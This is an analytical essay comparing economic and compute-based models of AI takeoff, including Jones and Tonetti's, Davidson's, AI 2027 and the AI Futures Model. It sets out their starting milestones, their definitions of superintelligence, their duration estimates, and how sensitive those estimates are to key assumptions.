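Computers are the standard historical example. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. The quoted essay, Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), explains that this is because a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

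The example shows that enormous progress in one input can leave growth almost unchanged, but it is less informative about AI that can also choose the matrix. Such AI belongs in the lower rows of the table, where the cap depends mostly on σ. With 95% of the economy automated, increasing σ from 0.3 to 0.75 raises the cap from less than fourfold to 8,000-fold.

### When no essential task is left

Full automation removes the cap, as it does in GATE. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which the machines also keep improving, so output grows faster than exponentially. In the paper's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

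Land and natural resources could still prevent a singularity. If their share of the economy stays at 5%, growth settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress, so technological progress of 1% a year would produce growth of 20% a year. With today's capital share, the same formula gives only 1.5 times the rate of technological progress. Trammell and Korinek are less sure about automating research alone, since growth might stay bounded if research has steps that extra AI researchers can't speed up.

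*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, assumes dates for full automation and calculates what happens to output and wages. Korinek and Suh define AGI as AI that can perform every task people can, and they assume that simpler tasks are automated before more complex ones. In one scenario, there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, so some work always remains for people. In the baseline AGI scenario, AI can perform every task within 20 years, and in the aggressive one within five. Both periods cover the time before AGI, not the time after it.

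### Decades of slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti instead estimate the speed of automation from history. In what they call a "heroic measurement", they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate how far machines had taken over each one. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

From this they infer that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had automated nothing more after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. These estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If automation was half as fast as those answers imply, the minimum gap between the two rates of improvement falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

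In this account, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so it gains nothing at first. The gain builds up over the following years, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. This describes gradual automation well, but if AI arrived at a tenth of the worker's cost, the firm would gain at once.

The simulation uses these estimates to model a feedback loop. Research produces ideas that improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both research and ordinary production. Higher output then pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti run the simulation with two sets of inputs, one based on all private business and one that makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry.

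| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people in improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining human tasks automated in the first year | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | Over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Feedback strength (Φ) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Infinite income | Not in the main case | Shortly before 2060 |

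In the private-business version, people in 2060 are only 13% richer than they would be if growth had stayed constant. Jones and Tonetti found that the growth paths look the same for 75 years whether 3% of tasks always need people, the human share shrinks towards zero, or it disappears altogether.

In the computer-industry version, income becomes infinite about 40 years after the simulation's 2020 start, unless some tasks always need people. The simple formula would give 23 years for the same feedback strength and initial growth. Jones and Tonetti attribute the slow explosion to weak links, which take 40 years to automate away.

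Those 40 years start from conditions that did not exist in 2020. Growth begins at 4.2%, about twice the actual trend, because machines throughout the economy are already improving as fast as computers. It is better to count the 40 years from whenever machines reach that rate of improvement.

The paper describes its numbers as preliminary, and they have already changed. The March 2026 version has growth approaching 10% in 2040 in the fast case, while Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post criticising a later version, gives 13%. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, arguing that AI will automate work earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. Jones's essay is closer to the slow end. Conversable Economist summarises it as predicting modest effects on growth for at least a decade or two.

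The critic has identified the most important assumption. At the initial rates in the table, automating half of the remaining human tasks would take 41 years in the slow version and 17 years in the fast one. The rates rise as the simulation runs, but AI does not become able to do nearly all cognitive work within a few years in either version. Jones and Tonetti regard their two versions as extremes, which is reasonable only if AI does not spread through the economy's tasks much faster than automation spread through the computer industry.

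### Linked research sectors

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, get a much shorter time by starting from automated AI research. Their model links several research sectors in a technological feedback loop. Better software makes AI researchers more productive, including those who design chips, and better chips allow more AI researchers to run. In a second, economic loop, higher output pays for more research and computing power.

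A simplified case with two sectors shows why the links matter. Suppose AI does all the research on software and on chips, and spending stays fixed. The AI workforce grows at the combined rate of software and chip improvement. In each sector, steady progress equals that sector's returns to research (r, in the sense of λ/β) times the growth of the workforce. Growth therefore accelerates if

r for software + r for chips > 1

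Returns (r) of 0.7 for software and 0.4 for chips would each be too low alone for growth to explode, but together they are enough. If AI does only part of the research in a sector, and the rest doesn't become a bottleneck, that sector's r counts in proportion to AI's share. The full condition applies the same reasoning to every sector and adds the economic loop. Davidson and colleagues tabulate how strongly each sector speeds up every other one, and growth explodes if the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1.

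*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports a surprisingly low threshold for explosive growth. If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% is enough. Automating 8% doubles the economy's steady growth rate. Automation has the greatest effect in chip research, because diminishing returns have been much weaker there than in other fields. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods.

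Davidson and colleagues warn that an explosion could take many decades if the feedback is only just strong enough to cross the threshold. Under the earlier formula, if growth starts at 3% and Φ is 1.05, income becomes infinite after 667 years.

Their best-known result is for a case far above the threshold. If AI does all software research and 5% of tasks in every other sector, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. The six years start when AI has taken over those tasks, not in 2026, so they exclude the time needed to automate software research. Superintelligence would come before the singularity, but the model doesn't include an estimate of how long before.

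The calculation also leaves out weak links. It assumes an elasticity of exactly 1 between tasks, so more AI labour can always make up for a shortage of human work, though less and less efficiently. If AI does 5% of the tasks in a sector, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises that sector's output by 41%, a millionfold increase doubles it, and further increases keep raising it without limit. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, even infinite AI labour on those tasks would add only about 2% to output, or 8% if displaced workers could move to the other tasks.

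Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that such bottlenecks are important and show that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. But the six-year figure doesn't account for this race between automation and bottlenecks, so it is best read as illustrating how fast the loops could work if nothing slowed them down. It doesn't contradict Jones and Tonetti's 40 years, because in their simulation AI never suddenly takes over all AI software research.

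### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Both of those durations assume some future amount of automation. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, mentioned earlier, concerns how much AI already helps to improve itself. The threshold is a 15% gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the estimated gain is 9%.

The 15% comes from multiplying three quantities round the loop:

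returns to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first quantity as 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. They estimate the third from the relationship between training compute and index scores, which implies that multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points. For the product of the three quantities to exceed 1, the second must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

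This condition can also be stated in terms of efficiency doublings, each of which adds about 4.5 points to the index. With returns of 1, the next doubling arrives as quickly as the last only if research effort doubles, so those 4.5 points must make AI useful enough to double research productivity.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with the company's first coding agent in February 2025. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, but meeting the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold increase.

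The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say themselves. It comes from engineers' reports, and faster engineering speeds up only part of research. If the true increase were twofold, the gain would be just over 4% per point. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. That would lower the returns to research and raise the threshold.

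Other uncertainties, by contrast, make self-sustaining acceleration more plausible. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate in the paper, the returns to research roughly double and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the gain may have been higher recently. If one of the two doublings that make up the fourfold gain came with the last four points, the gain was about 19% for each of those points. Because the gain has been rising, Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

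The comparison of 9% with 15% is therefore too uncertain to show whether AI research was above or below the threshold in September 2026. It is more useful for identifying what to measure. It also leaves out the economic loops, which would make the condition easier to meet but work more slowly. The threshold is a condition for acceleration, so the comparison doesn't estimate how long the transition from AGI to superintelligence would take.

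### Fast AI in a slow economy

If these models are right about weak links, AI could improve very quickly while output grows only slightly faster than before. AI research is a tiny part of the economy, so even a huge increase in its speed adds little to output directly. The gains come when other industries use the resulting AI, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey that suggests this has barely begun. About nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

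New technology has to pass through two sets of bottlenecks before it raises output. The first is in research outside AI. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates that a small improvement in machines speeds up a field of research only in proportion to their share of its budget. If machines account for a fifth of spending on cancer research, making them 10% more productive speeds up that research by about 2%. The second set is in production, where the resulting discoveries improve some tasks but not others.

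AI may also improve mostly in skills that help AI research more than they help other businesses. Even useful AI may replace tasks on which the economy spends little, or tasks whose price falls so far that they soon account for little spending. GATE produces much faster growth than Jones and Tonetti's model, partly because it uses an elasticity of 0.61 instead of 0.3, and partly because its planner invests ahead of full automation.

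Slow economic growth is weak evidence against a short takeoff. An AI company could go from automated research to superintelligence in a year while national statistics showed growth of 2% or 3%. Growth matters more for a takeoff that lasts many years, because AI companies then need revenue or investment to keep buying chips.

Superintelligence itself might not change this immediately. If it could do all cognitive work but no physical work, Jones and Tonetti's formula with an elasticity of 0.3 implies a one-time increase in output of 19% to 78%, depending on how many displaced workers find other jobs. Any further increase would have to come from its discoveries, including better robots, which would take time to build and install.

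## Where each model starts and stops the clock

The models' estimates range from months to decades, partly because they measure different intervals. The wording of a milestone can change a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. The median date for full automation of labour, which also requires companies to adopt the machines, was 2116.

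### Starting points

From weakest to strongest, the main starting points are AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, automated coding, ASARA, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and AI that can do 100% of cognitive tasks. This order is approximate because the first and last milestones describe how many kinds of work AI can do, while the middle three describe how well it does one kind. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, software is about 2% of the US economy and cognitive work about a third, so an AI that did only software work could do about 6% of cognitive tasks by value, well short of Davidson's 20% starting point. Automated coding comes after that point only if AI first learns to do a lot of other work.

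ASARA comes before the SAR because its copies match only a company's average researcher, and Davidson and Houlden think ASARA is probably closer to AI 2027's superhuman coder. The speed-ups in the two models fit this view. In AI 2027, research goes 5 times as fast with a superhuman coder and 25 times as fast with a SAR, while Davidson and Houlden's median for ASARA is 8 times. However, their simple equation gives 15, which would put ASARA proportionally closer to the SAR.

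The AI Futures Model's SAR doesn't have to be faster or more numerous than the people it replaces, so it could do much less work than ASARA.

A SAR might also be unable to do most other jobs, and AI that could do every job might fall short of the best AI researchers. Davidson's 100% milestone requires enough computing power for AI to replace everyone who does cognitive work, but the AI only has to do their jobs as well as they do. TED-AI, the nearest milestone in the AI Futures Model, has to match top experts but needs less computing power. It only has to be able to do any 10% of remote jobs at once, using half of the computing power available for AI in the United States. GATE's 100% milestone also includes physical work, so it is probably the latest of these starting points.

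Moving the start changes the duration even within one model. AI 2027's median takeoff lasts 13 months measured from the superhuman coder, but nine months measured from the superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

### What counts as superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave probably the best-known definition of the term: a mind that far outperforms people in "virtually all domains of interest". *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) gives definitions of the three forms he distinguished. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

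The endpoint also depends on whom the AI has to beat. As *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) points out, Bostrom compared machines with the combined intellectual ability of humanity as well as with individuals. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a similarly high bar by requiring a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do it in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because with unlimited technology they could build a superintelligence to solve the problem.

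Minds can get faster without getting more intelligent. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes an explosion in speed from one in intelligence. In Hutter's scenario, as Genewein and colleagues retell it, digital minds in a virtual world that ran faster and faster might notice only that the physical world seemed to slow down.

### Five kinds of endpoint

Davidson's framework, GATE and Kwa's model measure progress by the share of human tasks that AI can do. That share cannot exceed 100%, so any conclusion about superintelligence requires a second milestone beyond human ability, an estimate of how far away it is and a rate of progress towards it. Davidson used his judgement for these when he estimated that superintelligence would take less than another year.

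AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model define their endpoints as a multiple of the gap between human experts. This is the only kind of endpoint that directly describes AI better than the best human, but it needs a scale that continues past the best human. The AI Futures Project extends the scale by imagining an unlimited number of parallel Earths and asking how rare a person of the required ability would be. Such a person may be biologically impossible, so using the scale requires assuming that it still measures something real at that level. The models also calculate their general milestones from skill at AI research, which requires assuming that this skill carries over to other fields.

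Forethought's models measure gains in efficiency, which Davidson and Houlden express in years of progress at the recent pace. To tell whether a given gain would produce superintelligence, one needs to know how much ability each tenfold increase in effective compute adds.

Economists' models, and GATE after full automation, describe growth rates. We can't infer anything about superintelligence from a forecast that output will grow 30% a year without also estimating how capable AI must be to produce that growth and how quickly businesses adopt it.

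Some calculations, including Solomonoff's and the fast version of Jones and Tonetti's model, end at a mathematical singularity. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. To estimate when superintelligence arrives, a reader of these models has to choose a finite level and check that the equation still holds there.

### Two test cases

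Suppose one company runs a billion copies of an AI that is as good as a human expert in every field, but no better. Another company has a single system that is far better than any human at AI research and ordinary at everything else. The table shows which kinds of endpoint each company has reached.

| Endpoint | A billion expert-level copies | One brilliant AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Share of human tasks | 100% of cognitive tasks | Its brilliance adds nothing |
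| Gap between experts | Not superintelligent | Superhuman in AI research only |
| Efficiency gain | Large | Large |
| Economic growth rate | Could rise sharply | Little change at first |
| Singularity | Not reached | Not reached |

Whether the billion copies count as a superintelligence depends on whether one judges each copy or the whole group. Together they could be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but not a quality superintelligence. By Genewein and colleagues' standard, they have more than enough labour. Thirty thousand experts working for ten years provide 300,000 years of work, which a billion copies running at human speed would provide in under three hours. But if the problem takes ten years of steps that must happen in order, the copies can't finish it in one year unless they think faster or find a shorter route. Genewein and colleagues place a system that matches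 but doesn't exceed experts across many tasks between AGI and superintelligence.

An AI that is brilliant only at research is what *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calls a "savant", a system that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few fields, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and that of Genewein and colleagues both exclude savants. In AI 2027's terms, the system could be a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), but not an artificial superintelligence (ASI).

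Efficiency is the only measure on which both cases score highly. Davidson and Houlden count one doubling of software each time AI becomes as useful for research as twice as many copies would be. Going from 30,000 copies to a billion is 15 doublings, or nearly two years of overall progress in their units, even if no copy becomes smarter. A single system whose insights helped AI research as much would also count for 15 doublings, even if it learned nothing else.

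### Labour, intelligence and breadth

The billion copies illustrate Ord's distinction between growth in labour and growth in intelligence. Models that treat better software as more workers avoid having to measure intelligence, which is hard, but they describe only how much human-level work AI could do. Ord regards them as something of a lower bound on progress, because AI could also work on making itself smarter, and the best strategy would presumably combine more labour with greater intelligence. His argument is a good reason to expect more progress than the models show, but it doesn't help estimate when a quality superintelligence would arrive, because a model of labour alone could show labour growing indefinitely without ever producing one.

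Davidson and Houlden partly model intelligence by converting ability into extra copies, but they measure ability only by its effect on AI research.

The brilliant researcher illustrates a distinction that Cunningham and colleagues draw between narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which produce value in the wider economy. AI needs only narrow capabilities to keep improving its own software, so progress in them could accelerate while its other abilities improved slowly.

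Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much they gain from each improvement in algorithms. Suppose that every time algorithms double in efficiency, their efficiency starts growing 15% faster, but a given percentage gain then adds 19% less to broad capabilities. Algorithmic progress keeps accelerating, while the growth of broad capabilities slows by about 7% with each doubling (1.15 × 0.81 ≈ 0.93).

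Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already outperform humans at many well-defined optimisation tasks, while a shortage of data could hold back other abilities. They admit that the division is a strong simplification. The acceleration might also cover other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and could eventually spread further. Even so, a model of AI research alone could correctly predict the length of a narrow takeoff and still be wrong by years about when superintelligence arrives.

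### From efficiency to ability

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt makes the most detailed attempt to convert gains in efficiency into gains in ability. His median guess is that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in the first year after AI automates AI research. He then asks how much more capable that growth would make AI.

He says each order of magnitude could provide three times as many copies, make them 1.25 times as fast and improve their rank among human professionals 20-fold. Going from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th best is a tenfold improvement in rank. Beyond first place, another tenfold improvement means being the best on ten Earths instead of one.

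| | At full automation of AI research | After six orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed, compared with a human | 50 times | 200 times |
| Equivalent number of human-speed workers | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Rank in AI research | About 10th best human | Best of 10 million Earths |
| Rank in similar professions | About 100th best human | Best of a million Earths |

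Greenblatt thinks rank understates progress beyond the human range. In the board game Go, he guesses that the best program one could now build would use three to eight orders of magnitude more effective compute than is needed to beat the best human, and would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. He therefore prefers to measure ability in standard deviations, and estimates a gain of about 1.2 per order of magnitude of effective compute. At that rate, six orders of magnitude would take AI from slightly below the best humans to about six standard deviations above them.

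This allows a rough comparison with the AI Futures Model's ASI. In a profession of two million people, the best is about five standard deviations above the median. ASI has to exceed the best by twice that gap, or ten standard deviations. Greenblatt's AI starts one standard deviation below the best human, so it would need to gain 11. That takes about nine orders of magnitude, so it would fall short after six. If progress followed rank instead, reaching the same level would take about 35 orders of magnitude, more than twice the highest ceiling that Davidson and Houlden originally allowed for software. Whether better software alone could ever produce ASI can therefore depend on how one extends the human scale.

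Greenblatt is certain that the AIs he describes, which would supply as much labour as four billion workers, would together vastly outcompete the whole world at cognitive tasks. They would probably meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence several orders of magnitude before meeting the AI Futures Model's.

The figure of 1.2 standard deviations comes from a few comparisons between models. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, and its gains ranged from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, to 1.9 on a calculus exam. Other evidence points to faster gains. The relationship between brain size and IQ implies two to six standard deviations per order of magnitude, and the training of the Go program AlphaGo Zero implies two to four. At four standard deviations per order of magnitude, ASI would be less than three orders of magnitude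 away instead of nine.

All this evidence comes from within or near the human range. Greenblatt warns that in some fields, being six standard deviations better than the best human might bring little practical benefit. He also describes the post as more speculative and confusing than his usual work, but it is useful because it makes explicit a step that efficiency-based forecasts usually leave out.

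Davidson and Houlden rely on Greenblatt's estimate when they place AI 2027's ASI about ten years of progress beyond ASARA. They assume that a company's median researcher is about the 1,000th best in the world, so the gap between the median and the best is a factor of 1,000 in rank. An SIAR is two such gaps beyond the best, a factor of a million, and ASARA starts about a factor of 100 below the best. The distance from ASARA to SIAR is therefore a factor of 100 million, which corresponds to six orders of magnitude on Greenblatt's figures, or about six years of recent progress. They assume the remaining four years, from SIAR to ASI, without calculating them.

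Greenblatt also suggests a method that doesn't use effective compute. If AI took two years to improve from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best researchers, five more years at the same pace would take it 2.5 such gaps further, which is more than the two needed for an SIAR. This method replaces a guess about standard deviations with an observation, but nobody can make that observation until AI has passed through the human range. The estimate would also have to be corrected for any help AI gave to research during those two years.

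### From AI research to every other field

Greenblatt applies nearly the same gains to AI research and to other professions, while the AI Futures Model estimates separately how far other fields lag behind. It places TED-AI beyond a SAR by a multiple of the gap in research skill between the median and the best researcher. This multiple is a rough estimate, but it is one of the inputs that most affect the time from automated coding to ASI.

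The two skills remain linked in every run, so once AI becomes good enough at research, it also becomes superhuman at everything else. The model can lengthen the delay between the two, but it can't represent an AI that excels at research and stays ordinary elsewhere, because the necessary data don't exist. Davidson and Houlden's simulation has no separate variable for general ability and represents AI's abilities as a single quantity, which corresponds to how good AI is at AI research.

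### Which endpoints convert into one another

Four conversions are possible if one states an assumption:

| From | To | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A share of tasks below 100% | Efficiency gain | How much effective compute separates that share from 100% |
| Efficiency gain | Gap between experts | Standard deviations gained per order of magnitude |
| Lead over humans in AI research | Lead over humans in every field | How far research skill carries over |
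| Singularity in software | Efficiency gain | The doubling ratio stays constant |

If each doubling of software takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the first ten doublings take 97% of the time to the singularity, the point at which the modelled software level becomes infinite. The date of the singularity is therefore a good approximation to the date of any large gain. If each doubling takes 0.9 times as long, the first ten take only 65% of the time, so the software level chosen as the endpoint matters much more.

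The share of tasks that AI can do is 100% whether AI barely matches people at every task or far surpasses them, so it can't be used to measure AI's lead over the best humans.

We cannot infer how capable AI is from economic growth rates. GATE's economy can grow more than 30% a year with AI that is no better than people, because it can keep adding digital workers. We also cannot infer this from the date at which income becomes infinite in the fast version of Jones and Tonetti's model, because that economy could automate every task without any machine being smarter than the best human.

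## The estimates side by side

The published durations range from a few months to four decades, and few of them cover the same interval. The table lists them by date. Italics mark forecasters' judgements that adjust or go beyond their models, and all other rows are model output. A blank cell means the model produces no estimate.

| Model | Date | Start | End | Central duration | Spread | Does compute grow? | Is the end superintelligence? |
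|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's framework | 2023 | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | 100% | 2.9 years | 0.8 to 12.5 years (10th to 90th percentile) | Yes | No |
| *Davidson's adjusted view* | 2023 | 20% | 100% | 3 years | 0.3 to 20 years (10th to 90th percentile) | Yes | No |
| *Davidson's view of the next stage* | 2023 | AGI | Superintelligence | Under 1 year | | Yes | Yes |
| GATE | March 2025 | | AI can do every task | | | Yes | No |
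| AI 2027 forecast | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | ASI | 13 months | 3 months to over 70 years (80% range) | No | Yes |
| Davidson and Houlden | August 2025 | ASARA | Three years of AI progress | 7 months, with median inputs | 41% within 4 months, 56% within a year | No | No |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's inputs | December 2025 | Automated Coder | ASI | About 5 years | 26% under 1 year, 43% under 3 years | Yes | Yes |
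| *Lifland's adjusted view* | December 2025 | Automated Coder | ASI | About 2 years | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 years | Yes | Yes |
| *Kokotajlo's adjusted view* | December 2025 | Automated Coder | ASI | About 1.5 years | | Yes | Yes |
| Kwa's model for METR | February 2026 | | 99% of AI research automated | | | Yes | No |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast version | 2026 | All machines improve as fast as computers | Infinite income | 40 years | | | No |
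| Davidson and colleagues | 2026 | AI does all software research and 5% of other tasks | Singularity | Within 6 years | | Yes | No |
| Tadepalli | October 2026 | | Self-sustaining acceleration | | Occurs in 49% of simulations | No | No |
| Davidson's toy model | Late 2026 | Late 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 year, if an explosion happens | | | Yes |

Only two of the simulations end at superintelligence and report a spread, and the AI Futures Project built both. The judgements need separate rows because their adjustments to the simulation results are large. Lifland's adjustment reduces the median of his own simulation from about five years to about two.

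### A thousandfold gain in efficiency

The estimates can be compared by the time from full automation of AI research until AI training is a thousand times as efficient, with no new chips. Davidson and Houlden assume that training efficiency has recently doubled every six months. At that pace, the ten doublings required would take five years.

Four of the models allow an estimate, each with its own conversion:

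- In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, each doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings of software. Twenty software doublings take 187 days with median inputs.
- Davidson's 2023 study for Open Philanthropy suggests a first doubling of about a month and an r of 1.25. If researchers don't duplicate one another's work, ten doublings take just under six months.
- The AI 2027 forecast has no variable for efficiency. At Greenblatt's 20-fold gain in rank per order of magnitude, the millionfold lead in rank of its superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) puts it 4.6 orders of magnitude beyond the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). A thousandfold gain covers 65% of that distance. At the forecast's speeds, that takes about three months.
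- In the AI Futures Model, improvements in research taste alone make each doubling of efficiency take 2^(0.315−0.248) = 1.05 times as long as the last. The speed of research when a SAR arrives varies from run to run, so this calculation borrows Davidson and Houlden's eightfold speed-up. Ten doublings then take nine months.

The last column extends the calculation to a millionfold gain. For AI 2027, this goes beyond the SIAR, so the calculation also uses Davidson and Houlden's guess that ASI is four orders of magnitude beyond that.

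| Model | First doubling, days | Thousandfold gain, months | Millionfold gain, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 forecast | 17 | 3 | 5 |
| Davidson's framework | 30 | 6 | 7 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 22 | 6 | 15 |
| AI Futures Model, taste only | 23 | 9 | 24 |

For a thousandfold gain, the longest estimate is only three times the shortest, a much smaller gap than the headline figures suggest. Some of this agreement is artificial, because two of the four rows use the same initial speed-up. Each row is also a single run with central inputs, so it leaves out the uncertainty. AI 2027's SAR is more capable than ASARA, so its estimate starts from a later point, when research is already faster.

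The estimates differ more for larger gains, and for a millionfold gain the longest is five times the shortest. By Greenblatt's figures, the AI Futures Model's ASI is about nine orders of magnitude beyond AI slightly below the best humans. At the pace in the bottom row, that gain would take four years, close to the five-year median of the full simulation, although the simulation also includes the stage before a SAR and growth in chips. Lifland's higher estimates of research taste from August 2026 would shorten the times in the bottom row to 8 and 18 months.

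The other models don't fit this comparison. In *GATE*, software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025, so a thousandfold gain after full automation is possible only if software has improved less than tenfold by then. At the recent pace of threefold a year, software would pass tenfold in early 2027. Kwa's and Tadepalli's equations never reach full automation, so there is no starting point to measure from. In the model from Davidson and colleagues, the singularity takes six years, which is an upper limit for any finite gain. That limit is too loose to be useful here, because people alone would make a thousandfold gain in only five years at the old pace.

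### Doubling ratios in different units

Comparing the models by their doubling ratios can be misleading because AI 2027's ratio of about 0.7 applies to doublings of the progress multiplier, while Davidson and Houlden's median of 0.97 applies to doublings of software. In their simulation, a doubling of software multiplies the speed of research by only 2^0.3, a 23% increase, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Doubling the multiplier therefore takes more than three doublings of software, and the small changes in pace add up over those doublings.

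The table converts each ratio into the other unit. For AI 2027, which has no software level, it assumes the same 23%.

| Model | Ratio per doubling of the multiplier | Ratio per doubling of software |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 forecast | 0.7 | 0.90 |
| Davidson and Houlden, median inputs | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| AI Futures Model, taste only | 1.2 | 1.05 |

Even the last column mixes two units, because Davidson and Houlden measure software in equivalent copies of the AI and the AI Futures Model measures it in training efficiency. But both columns give the same order: AI 2027 accelerates most, Davidson and Houlden's median run accelerates slightly at first, and the AI Futures Model slows down unless something besides taste also speeds up progress.

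Davidson and Houlden's model nearly matches AI 2027's in runs that accelerate. Davidson and Houlden use 2.5 as a typical r for such runs, although the midpoint of the part of their range above 1 is nearer 1.9. An r of 2.5 gives a ratio of 0.66 per doubling of the multiplier, and an r of 1.9 gives 0.72, on either side of AI 2027's 0.7. The two models therefore give largely similar pictures of a software intelligence explosion, but differ on how likely one is.

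### Changing one assumption at a time

Davidson and Houlden's median run is a convenient base for testing the assumptions. Each row below changes one input and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 15 months |
| Initial speed-up of 2 instead of 8 | 2 years | 5 years |
| Initial speed-up of 32 | 6 weeks | 4 months |
| r starts at 0.6 instead of 1.2 | 5 years | Over 1,000 years |
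| r starts at 2.4 | 3 months | 3.5 months |
| Ceiling 6 years of progress away instead of 11 | 7 months | 19 years |
| Ceiling 16 years of progress away | 6 months | 11 months |
| Chips grow 2.6-fold a year | 5 months | 11 months |
| Elasticity between labour and experiment compute of 0.83 instead of 1 | 3.7 years | Centuries |

A larger initial speed-up shortens the whole timeline in proportion. This difference is enough to explain why AI 2027 reaches the thousandfold gain sooner than Davidson and Houlden's model. With AI 2027's multiplier of 25 instead of 8, their median run would take two months, compared with three in AI 2027.

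Doubling r shortens the time to the thousandfold gain by three months, while halving it adds four and a half years. Raising r can't save more than the few months the gain already takes, but lowering it can add any amount of time. An error in r therefore changes the estimate more on the slow side, and its effect grows with the size of the gain.

The ceiling hardly affects the thousandfold gain but is the main influence on the millionfold one. With the nearest ceiling, a millionfold gain uses up five-sixths of all possible improvement, and by then returns have almost vanished. Forecasters who disagree about physical limits can therefore still agree about the first few months of an intelligence explosion.

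The row with a growing chip supply uses Kwa's growth rate. In this calculation, more chips help by running both more AI researchers and more experiments. They save less than a month in the median run, but when r starts at 0.6, they cut the time to a thousandfold gain from five years to 2.4.

An elasticity of 0.83 is within the range Davidson considers most likely, yet it lengthens the estimate from six months to almost four years. The row probably overstates the delay, because it leaves out Davidson's point that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. Still, no other input has so large an effect when changed so little.

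Retraining matters much less here. In their variant with retraining, Davidson and Houlden assume that training time must halve whenever the pace of research doubles, and that this uses up one extra doubling of software. At an r of 1.2, software must double about 20 times for the pace to double, so one more doubling makes little difference. In a strongly accelerating run, where the pace doubles with every five doublings of software, the extra doubling noticeably reduces the acceleration.

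### The models' ratings of one another

AI 2027's median falls towards the fast end of the range in Davidson and Houlden's later model, which gives a roughly 20% chance of a faster intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Model, also later, makes that speed more likely, with 38% of runs at least as fast.

By coincidence, 38% is also the share of runs in which research taste alone makes successive doublings faster. Doublings speed up as sharply as in AI 2027 in only 17% of runs, so many of the runs that match its duration must have gentler acceleration. AI Futures Project points out that growth in chips and further automation of coding make takeoff faster than the taste ratio alone would imply.

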